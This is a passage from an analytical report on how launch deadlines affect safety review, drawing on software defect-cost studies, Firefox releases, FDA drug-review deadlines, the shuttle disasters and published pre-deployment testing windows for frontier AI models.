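None of the testing experiments measured how much a finding affects a release decision. The students handed in their lists, and no one had to postpone a launch because of them. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment on a related decision, in which people under high time pressure were less willing to continue a troubled software project. This counts against the idea that pressure always makes people continue despite bad news. However, a manager who is short of time might favour abandoning a project, which ends the work, but resist postponing a launch, which prolongs it.

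Fehrenbacher and Smith, whose experiment is also in the review, found that people choosing software to buy searched for information best when they were under time pressure and also had to explain their choice in writing. A company could easily adopt the same rule for launches by requiring whoever approves a release to write down why the evaluators' findings don't justify a delay.

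## Project records on late-found defects and release schedules

A student in a testing experiment only has to list defects, but a company also has to fix them, and the cost of each fix affects whether the company makes it before release. Many software engineers believe that this cost rises steeply the longer a defect goes unnoticed. If the same is true of AI models, a problem that evaluators find in the last week before launch is more likely to be waived than one they find during training.

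The more the cost of fixing a problem rises after release, the longer a company should test. In the earlier example, a product had 20 problems and testers had about a 5% chance a day of finding each one. Suppose that fixing a problem before release costs 1 and each day of delay also costs 1. If a fix after release costs 100, the cheapest plan is to test for about 92 days. If the later fix costs 10, the figure that Huang and Lyu took from Barry Boehm, the cheapest plan is 44 days, and if it costs 5, 28 days. If it costs only 1.5, the company should release at once.

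### Where the cost curve came from

*Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) charts the cost of fixing an error at each phase of a project, combining results from IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the American defence contractor TRW, where Boehm worked. According to a later book chapter, *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, a change after delivery fairly consistently cost about 100 times as much in these studies as a change in the requirements phase, when a team is still deciding what the software should do.

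Defects found late take more work to fix because later work builds on them. By the time testers notice a bad requirement, programmers have written code for it and others have written manuals and training material, and the team has to redo and retest all of this. Boehm thought deadlines made the problem worse because managers under pressure to finish on schedule deliver the software with its errors. Deadlines also affected the early reviews that should have caught those errors. Reviewers often received a huge stack of paper at 9:00 a.m. and had to resolve every problem in it by 5:30 p.m. that day. Boehm recommended giving reviewers the documents between a week and a month before the meeting.

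Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, went back to the original studies and found that "cost" could mean calendar time, hours of work or price. For TRW and GTE, they couldn't tell whether it meant effort or money. Nobody had published the individual data points, so other researchers couldn't check the curve.

Boehm later qualified the claim. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) says the ratio is often 100 to 1, but closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Boehm and Basili also thought that good design could greatly reduce the ratio in large, critical systems by confining most fixes to small, separate modules.

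A less careful paper from IBM reports that an error costs five to ten times less to repair in the requirements stage than during coding, and 20 times more in maintenance than during coding. Multiplying these figures gives a ratio of between 100 and 200 for maintenance versus requirements, and the paper's chart puts the savings at "as much as" 200 to 1.

Another popular set of ratios appears in a textbook by Roger Pressman, which puts the cost of correcting an error at 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about poorly supported claims in software engineering, traces them in his notes, *Rubric*, to 1981 course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute, an internal training programme and not a research body. *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), from the software newsletter Computer Things, concludes that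 the chart of these ratios is invented as far as anybody knows. Bossavit concludes more cautiously that if any project data lie behind the ratios, they date from 1981 or earlier.

In *Diseased disciplines*, Bossavit describes how writers misreported a chart that Robert Grady presented in 1999. Grady's chart covered defects that had already reached customers and showed that those that originated earlier cost more to fix. Writers who cited him drew a different chart, in which a requirements defect costs more the later someone finds it. As far as Bossavit could establish, Grady's underlying study hadn't accurately recorded repair times and used averages from other studies instead.

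Bossavit concluded that the evidence for Boehm's curve doesn't meet "any reasonable standard" of research, according to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013). The curve may still be right, however. Menzies and colleagues found five later reports based on real projects or companies, several of which described steep increases. At one workshop, engineers from Toshiba and IBM put the late-to-early ratio for large projects at 137 and 117, but they didn't publish their data. By contrast, certain noncritical defects at NASA's Johnson center took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

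### Repair times in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects run by 45 organisations between 2006 and 2014. The software included banking systems, medical devices and engineering tools. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers time their work, check it against a list of their own common mistakes, and then have colleagues inspect it. The developers also recorded when each defect was introduced and removed.

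The researchers estimated the repair time per defect by dividing the length of each review or testing session by the number of defects the team fixed in it. They compared defects that arose in the same phase but lasted different lengths of time, and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant at the 99% level and not small. The table gives median repair times in minutes for four of the five phases they studied.

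| When the defect arose | Earliest review | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

The only difference that passed the researchers' test is not in the table. Mistakes from the planning phase took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in a unit test, a threefold increase that is far below what the famous curve predicts. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* convinced Wilson (2021), who had taught the curve for more than twenty years, that it was wrong.

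The medians don't show how long the slowest repairs took. The slowest tenth of requirements defects each took more than 42 minutes to fix in the earliest review and more than 126 minutes in system testing. The spread of the results implies that at least a quarter of those fixed in system testing took 108 minutes or more, while three-quarters of those fixed in the earliest review took 33 minutes or less. Repair times varied so much that these differences didn't pass the test either. But the slowest repairs should matter more than the median to a company worried about a few severe problems.

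The projects were also small, with medians of six people, 61 days and about 4,200 lines of code. Boehm had already reported a flatter curve for small projects. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began, so the result may partly reflect how carefully they worked. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. About a quarter of the fixes changed only documentation, and the analysis ignored the severity of defects.

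The data also stop at delivery, which matters more for AI launches. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported 40-fold to 100-fold increases even before delivery, so a large effect should have appeared in their own data. This is a good argument against the old curve, but it doesn't show how hard defects are to fix once customers have the product.

They also measured working time rather than delay. A repair that takes 24 minutes can hold up a launch for a week if the team then has to repeat its tests. That delay gives managers a reason to grant a waiver, even though the repair is quick.

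Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) analyses 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project. Repair time rose modestly, roughly with the square root of the number of phases between a mistake and its detection, so a defect detected after four phases took about twice as long to fix as one detected after one phase.

How long a defect takes to fix may depend more on its kind than on its age. Computer Things cites research by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six days or more to fix included unwanted interactions between features and poor performance of the whole system. Such bugs tend to come from the design. Testers often can't see them until the parts are working together, so they would make late repairs look slower even if fixing them would have taken just as long at any time.

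### Pressure on budgets and schedules

In *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003) analyzed company data and found a U-shaped relation between time pressure and both project length and effort. Teams under a little pressure finished sooner and with less effort than teams under none, but beyond some point, more pressure made projects take longer and require more effort. Time pressure had no significant effect on quality.

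The later and better-known version of this research, Nan and Harter's *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (2009), supports a narrower conclusion. Nan and Harter predicted a U-shaped effect for both budget and schedule pressure, but found a significant one only for budget pressure. Summaries often lose this distinction. *Time Pressure Improves Productivity*, an article by the consultancy Mountain Goat Software, cites them for the claim that cutting a team's estimates by up to 20% speeds up delivery, and presents this as an effect of time pressure in general.

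This is therefore weak evidence that a tight launch date makes AI evaluators more productive, or that it does no harm. A study can easily miss a moderate loss of quality, and most of the research that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed found that time pressure lowers quality. If excessive pressure does lengthen projects, it could also cause the training overruns that cut into evaluation.

### Firefox's six-week releases

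In 2011 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox web browser, began releasing a major version every six weeks instead of many months apart. This gave testers much less time for each version. Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases would improve quality and bring new features to users faster.

Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox versions from before and after Mozilla switched to rapid releases. With rapid releases, users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the program crashed sooner after users started it. Khomh, Adams and colleagues extended this research in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (2014) and noted that shorter cycles put developers and testers under more pressure.

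Mozilla fixed bugs faster under rapid releases, but *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) reports that it fixed a smaller proportion of reported bugs than under traditional releases. Both results would follow if developers quickly fixed the easy bugs and left the hard ones for a later version. Average repair time can therefore improve while more of the hard bugs remain in the product.

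Mäntylä and colleagues also examined how testing changed. They analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 tests, most of them manual, from five traditional releases and nine rapid ones, and checked their interpretation with a Mozilla test engineer. Testers had run the whole set of tests for a traditional release, but for a rapid release they concentrated on the features and possible regressions (things that used to work and might have broken) that carried the highest risk, and examined those more deeply. Mozilla also found it harder to maintain a large community of volunteer testers and had to pay for more contractors.

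Narrower testing makes sense when most of the product hasn't changed. If a new version changes only the bookmarks and the video player, testers can reasonably rely on last month's results for much of the rest, though they may still miss a failure in a part nobody considered risky.

A later study suggests that Firefox isn't unique. Van Deursen, Gousios and colleagues studied 611 teams at the bank ING, comparing those that released quickly with those that released slowly. They used a survey of 461 people and records of code quality and delays. Rapid releases were late more often than slow ones, but by less time, and the software tended to have higher test coverage. The teams weren't randomly assigned their release cycles, so the better teams may simply have been more ready to release often. According to Computer Things, which is otherwise scathing about research in this field, the evidence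 is overwhelming that short cycles with fast feedback lead to better software than long ones.

The evidence does not justify limiting the testing of a large release to six weeks, because Mozilla planned for short cycles and put less new material into each version. A developer whose feature wasn't ready could hold it for the next version six weeks later, while under the old schedule the wait might have been many months. Short cycles therefore need not lower quality if testing continues throughout development and the company can quickly replace or withdraw a bad version.

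### Late problems in AI models

Derek Jones, who writes Shape of Code, suggests in a mailing-list post about the cost curve (*Another question*, 2018) that a fault is generally cheap to fix if the code is cheap to run, and expensive if testing the fix requires costly hardware or if customers already have a lot of hardware. For an AI model, the cost depends mainly on which remedy the developer chooses.

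A filter is usually the quickest safeguard to add. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can add one the day before launch or the week after. Anthropic, for example, routes risky requests to an older model. But the model keeps the dangerous ability, and anyone who gets around the filter or steals the weights can use it.

Retraining can address a problem in the model itself, but it resembles the late changes that worried Boehm because developers can't confine it to a small module and have to test the new version again. At UK AISI's pace, a serious finding two days before launch could mean up to four weeks of repeated light and standard tests on top of the retraining, even if an engineer found the cause in an afternoon.

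A fixed release date encourages companies to add filters rather than retrain the model, even when retraining would work better. It also encourages them to grant a waiver rather than do either. Restricting access is a useful compromise because the company can release the model to some customers on schedule while it works on the problem.

AI companies can only partly follow Mozilla's approach of leaving out an unfinished feature. They can launch a model without a web-browsing tool or an agent that controls a computer, but they usually can't remove one dangerous ability from the weights and ship everything else unchanged. Testers also can't assume that most of a new model works as the last one did, so testing only the parts they think have changed is riskier.

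Testing throughout training would help, since a developer who finds a problem in an early checkpoint can change the remaining training. However, Shape of Code points out that early detection has its own drawbacks and that some mistakes show up only when the parts of a system are combined. Testing early checkpoints is limited in the same way, because further training may remove a problem that evaluators spent a week investigating or add an ability they had no chance to find. Some behaviours, like those of Mythos Preview, emerge only in real use.

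A developer can easily withdraw a bad version of a model it hosts, as OpenAI did when it rolled back a ChatGPT update within days in 2025, but it can't recall copies of model weights that people have downloaded. Even a model that its developer can switch off in minutes may do harm for months if nobody notices the problem. Misuse is harder to detect than browser crashes, which browser makers can collect reports of automatically, because someone who gets a model to help plan an attack has every reason not to report it.

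In a discussion below the Shape of Code article, Jones observes that connecting devices to the internet makes updates cheaper but tempts companies "to not fully test before shipping". AI companies that host their own models face the same temptation. Less testing is reasonable for many faults, such as badly formatted tables, which users will complain about and the developer can correct.

The argument fails when a fault can do serious harm before anyone corrects it, because even an inexpensive repair can't undo an attack that has already happened. In the example at the start of this section, a company whose repairs cost 1 before release and 1.5 afterwards had no reason to test. If each problem that reaches the public also does harm worth 10, and the company counts that harm, it should test for about 47 days.

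## Drug approvals and shuttle flights decided against a deadline

Drug regulators and space agencies make decisions where a missed problem can kill people before anyone corrects it. They also work to target dates, so researchers can check whether decisions made close to those dates turned out worse than others. The drug records are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on safety review under a deadline. The inquiries into the two lost space shuttles add a detailed account of how managers treated problems they already knew about, which the drug records lack.

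### Target dates for drug reviews

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve the drug, at what doses and with what warnings. Before 1992 the FDA had no deadline for this decision, and in 1987 the median approval took 29 months, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians.

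In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA agreed to finish 90% of reviews by a target date. It has six months for "priority" drugs, which could significantly improve on existing treatments. It initially had 12 months for standard drugs, and has had ten since 1997. Within two years of the law, the median approval time had fallen to 17 months.

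Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review. Under the six-month target, a priority drug's chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. There was no such peak before the law that set the target. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month ten when the target was shortened from 12 months to ten, which is good evidence that the target caused it.

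The FDA has strong reasons to finish reviews just in time. Missing too many targets could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees, and anyone can see when a decision is late, while a bad approval may take years to discover. Once a review has missed its target, it can no longer count towards the 90% the agency aims to finish on time, so there is less reason to hurry.

### Safety problems after approval

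Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before the target date with drugs it approved at any other time. They reported that the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before the date, and the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. The odds that the manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet, were 3.3 times as high, though companies often do this for commercial reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal figure was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8.

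FDA officials objected immediately. They described the targets as guidelines that managers were free to miss, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. They also said they couldn't reproduce the results. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the target date. If so, the comparison group would be a small and perhaps unusual minority. But in Carpenter's data, only 28% of drugs fell in the two-month window, so the two sides must have classified many drugs differently.

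Carpenter published corrected figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA's own records had missed others. The outcome in this table is a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal.

| Version | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times | Approximate odds ratio |
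|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | 3.4 |

The corrections weakened the association but did not remove it. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the corrected one less than 1% of the time. About 13 of the 88 drugs had serious problems, compared with the four or five expected from the rate for other drugs.

The 2012 paper extended the analysis to 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved near the deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, and they received about 70% more safety alerts. The odds ratio for discontinued products fell to 1.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

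FDA staff later reached a different result. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal database of 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onwards. By 2016, companies had withdrawn 11 of them for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. How close a drug's approval came to its target date did not predict either outcome (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*). There were so few withdrawals that the study could easily have missed a real effect on them. The result on warnings is stronger because it rests on more cases and a longer follow-up than Carpenter had in 2008. One of the researchers, Clark Nardinelli, had written the FDA's letter disputing the original paper, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

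### Hard cases or hurried reviews

FDA reviewers may approve a straightforward drug early and argue over a worrying one until the target date. Drugs approved near the deadline would then cause more harm even if nobody had rushed.

Some evidence suggests that difficult drugs do take longer to review. In a study that Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues published in December 2025, drugs whose reviews lasted more than 400 days had their first safety action after approval in about a sixth of the time it took for drugs with shorter reviews, according to a summary by the medical publisher AJMC. This is probably because reviewers spend longer on drugs that already look dangerous.

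In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the disease, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. They also matched drugs approved near the deadline with similar ones approved at other times. These adjustments help, but they can't account for a reviewer's private unease about something like a few odd liver results.

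A better check compares drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs that took as long to approve before 1992, when there was no deadline. If hard cases just take about a year, the earlier drugs should have had as many problems. Carpenter and colleagues report that this comparison supported their conclusion. But doctors and regulators have since become better at detecting side effects, which may make the later drugs look worse.

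Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided much of the difficulty by studying dates unrelated to how long a review has lasted. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea granted 18.6% of their approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also surged at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in East Asia, although the East Asian group includes Japan, which celebrates New Year on 1 January. No regulator had a formal quota for the calendar year. Cohen and colleagues think officials wanted to finish pending work before these dates.

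To measure harm, they counted reports of adverse effects that doctors, patients and manufacturers sent to American and European databases. Drugs approved in December had roughly 20% more reports than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The American estimate narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, while the European one met it easily. The excess was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

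A popular drug collects more reports because more people take it. The American result held after adjustment for market size, but the European data didn't allow that adjustment. A drug approved in December, however, has been on the market for less time than one approved the previous January, which should lower its count.

Cohen and colleagues tested the hard-case explanation more directly than Carpenter could. Drugs approved in December were no more chemically novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review. They had more adverse reports than other drugs, but drugs due for a decision in December did not, which suggests that companies were not timing risky applications to be decided that month. Regulators still chose which drugs to finish before the holidays, so some hidden difference could remain, but this is the strongest evidence that haste itself makes approvals less safe.

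Their estimate that hurried approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year is much weaker. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December approvals a year by 240 extra reports each, and then by the 7.6% of American reports that involve a death. This assumes that the drug caused the death in each of those reports and that a less hurried review would have prevented it. They also acknowledge that hurried approval may save lives if regulators are normally too cautious.

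The evidence is less clear on what reviewers do differently when they hurry. Cohen and colleagues note that a rushed reviewer may approve an unsafe dose or fail to highlight a dangerous interaction with another drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of rushing to settle drug labels at the end of a review. Carpenter and colleagues found that outside advisory committees examined a smaller share of drugs once the FDA had deadlines. This evidence suggests that reviewers produced weaker findings, more than that managers ignored findings. However, Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee most of these problems from the data companies submit. If so, giving reviewers more time would prevent few of them.

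The FDA has recently tried much shorter reviews. Under a pilot programme started by its former commissioner Marty Makary, companies with a special voucher could get a decision in one or two months. Peter Stein, who used to head the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called that timeline almost an insult to reviewers, according to RAPS's *DIA*. Liu (2026) reported in November, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the FDA appears to have quietly shelved the programme. The health department insists that the programme is continuing, though the FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. It awarded only 22 in all. At Carpenter's corrected rates, 22 drugs would produce about one serious problem without a deadline effect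 and three with it, so the pilot is unlikely to settle whether the effect exists.

### The O-ring waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers published its report that June.

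NASA had known about damage to the O-rings for years. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the main O-ring in one joint and damaged the backup. In July, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center responded with a launch constraint, a formal block that somebody had to resolve or waive before each launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found no record of a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint, for Challenger's last flight. Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which witnesses called a mistake.

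The same manager was responsible for the boosters and for waiving the constraint on them, and no rule required him to tell the most senior managers. The commission concluded that the waivers had compromised flight safety.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because they expected the cold to stiffen the O-rings. They didn't want to launch below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then reversed it over their engineers' objections. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to show that it was safe.

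The commission also established that NASA was under relentless pressure to fly more often. It was aiming for 24 flights a year and had flown nine in 1985. But the commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for this launch, and NASA had already postponed it several times that month for other reasons. The effect of the general pressure on the final decision is an inference, although a reasonable one.

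The warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. The July constraint followed damage to a different type of joint from the one that failed on Challenger. The engineers' case about the cold was also incomplete, because the discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings and left out those without damage. NASA had the data on all the flights before the launch, but nobody presented it together. The commission later did, and found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

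The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated in 1989, from the data available before the Challenger launch, that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. A 13% risk is a very good reason to wait for a warmer day, but a shuttle launched at that risk would usually return safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, because each flight with damage returned safely. If she is right, a stricter waiver procedure might have changed little unless the waiver needed approval from someone who hadn't come to see the damage as normal.

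### Columbia and the date for Node 2

Seventeen years later, NASA was committed to delivering Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The White House and Congress had lost patience with the station's delays and costs, and the agency treated the date as a test of its credibility. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to it.

In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of its boosters. Managers declined to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required them to deal with it before the next launch. They asked for an analysis of the cause but made it due after the next flight, and later postponed the due date until after Columbia's planned return. Columbia launched in January 2003, and foam from the same part of the tank punched a hole in its wing. The shuttle broke up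 on re-entry, killing all seven crew.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board established the physical cause of the accident and found that NASA was under pressure to meet the Node 2 date. It concluded only that this pressure may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including the one about the October foam strike. NASA might have flown even without the deadline, because foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable photographs and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

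Waivers were also routine. When Columbia flew, more than 3,000 were in force for parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and NASA had not reviewed over a third of them in ten years. Almost all of these waivers preceded safe flights, so a waiver before an accident is weak evidence that waivers predict accidents. NASA lacked a way to pick out the few that mattered. The board recommended that an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, have the sole power to grant waivers.

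### How far the comparison with AI holds

The FDA's reviewers work for an agency that is separate from the drug company and can legally stop it from selling the drug. They aren't fully independent, since industry fees paid about half the cost of new drug reviews in 2008. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, although some laws now give governments time with it first. In this respect, developers are more like NASA, which managed the shuttle's construction, judged its safety and decided when to fly.

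The FDA's target date also differs from an AI company's launch date because it is for a decision, so the agency can meet it by rejecting the drug, while the company can meet its date only by launching. A drug reviewer who runs short of time therefore has an acceptable way to say no that an AI evaluator lacks.

Drug companies also know roughly what evidence they need. The FDA has traditionally expected at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, though faster routes now often accept fewer or shorter ones. Companies finish these trials before the FDA's review begins, so a deadline shortens only the time for studying the results. AI evaluators usually have to design, run and interpret their tests within the same few weeks. They have no comparable standard for how much evidence is enough, so a company can more easily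 accept whatever they have collected by the launch date.

All of this suggests that a deadline could do more damage to an AI evaluation than to a drug review. But an AI company that hosts its own model can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours of noticing a problem, whereas NASA could do nothing for Challenger after launch.

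## How long AI evaluators get and how their results change with time

Outside evaluators of recent AI models have usually had access for between three working days and three weeks, according to the published figures. By comparison, the FDA aims to finish even its faster drug reviews in six months. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access times published up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some entries may still be wrong.

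The table combines miclchen's list with figures from Charnock and colleagues, a joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), and METR's reports, such as METR (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5. US AISI was the American government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Version, access and stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Outside experts | Up to 7 months | OpenAI gave only the month when it began recruiting them |
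| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Outside red teamers | About 10 weeks before launch | Snapshots from several stages of training |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | METR also had o1-mini for 12 days |
| o1 (December 2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | A "limited period" | Early version with faults in using tools; longer testing could give clearer conclusions |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
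| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week | METR did most of the reported work in that week |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | METR described this as "only three weeks" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | External evaluators | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues consider this too short for thorough elicitation |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Checkpoint, the model's reasoning, and assurances from OpenAI |
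| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | 1 week or less | UK AISI had an early snapshot; Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Checkpoint and assurances from OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week | CAISI's week included at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI; CAISI; Apollo Research | 3 working days; 1 week; under 12 days | Apollo had two checkpoints and gave no formal assessment |
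| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints, for biology tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | API; a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and raw reasoning; no robust measurement of ability |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning; METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic |
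| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | API; preliminary, with no assessment of alignment |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | METR | Not stated | Early snapshot through an API, plus some information from Anthropic |

### Reading the access times

Some of these figures look inconsistent because people count days differently. OpenAI's system card for o3 lists METR's work as lasting 15 days, which matches METR's three weeks if those are working days. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, a week but only five working days before launch. Charnock and colleagues call this period one week in one place and less than a week in another.

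Long access to early versions of a model doesn't guarantee a long test of the final version. Outside red teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch, yet OpenAI employees said that staff had about a week to test it. Both accounts can be true because the red teamers started while OpenAI was still training the model.

The number of people also matters. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, assigned more than 70 experts to GPT-5 for several weeks. Charnock and colleagues assume the same staffing for short and long windows, so more days always mean more hours of expert work. An evaluator could partly make up for a short window with a larger team, as the groups of students under time pressure did in the jEdit experiment. An evaluator may also lose days at the start, and miclchen warns that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of testing.

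Testing windows have not clearly become shorter. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, that Anthropic now released a model every month or two and gave outside testers only days. This fairly described UK AISI's access, which fell from about a week for Anthropic's autumn 2025 models to three working days for Opus 4.6. But METR's time with Anthropic's models roughly doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 5.5.

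Ten business days is half the period that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Among the access periods of known length since the start of 2025, only METR's access to GPT-5 may have reached 20 business days. It began on 10 July, 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, though access may have ended before the launch. METR's work took three of those four weeks.

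### What evaluators can see

Evaluators could do much more in ten days with a model's weights than in ten days of sending it prompts. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat time as one of three parts of access, along with how deeply evaluators can examine the model and how much the developer tells them about it.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal calculations and train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them access to all of the internal calculations and to the filters around the model.

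METR had generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol by current standards. It had the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one with safeguards removed. Charnock and colleagues would still class this as black-box access. They think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but recommend at least grey-box access when a model is significantly more capable than the last. METR considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but tested it only through an API.

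Deeper access to a model can save evaluators time. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read outputs needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each next word could calculate the chance of that exact answer without having to generate it. Further training can also draw out abilities that prompting misses, but it takes time.

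Developers may want to limit deep access to their models because evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and APIs that don't release the weights. But company staff also have to supervise the evaluators, and they have little time to spare just before a launch.

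Information from the developer can replace some testing. METR used its own tests of Mythos 5.1 to supplement what Anthropic told it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model quotes METR as saying it also used a source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Another interview with Anthropic's staff might have changed METR's conclusion more than another week with the API. But such a conclusion depends on the developer answering fully and accurately, and METR can't check most of the answers within ten business days.

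### How results change with effort

The clearest case of extra work changing a result is from September 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now. METR was testing o1-preview, OpenAI's first public model trained to reason at length before answering. METR's first o1-preview agent did far worse than an agent using GPT-4o, an older model. After METR spent four days working on the scaffold, the o1-preview agent performed as well as the best public model.

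METR had six days to evaluate o1-preview. A team with two days would probably have wrongly reported that o1-preview was a weaker agent than its predecessor. METR later tailored a scaffold to the full o1 model, which raised the model's result to tasks that take a person about two hours.

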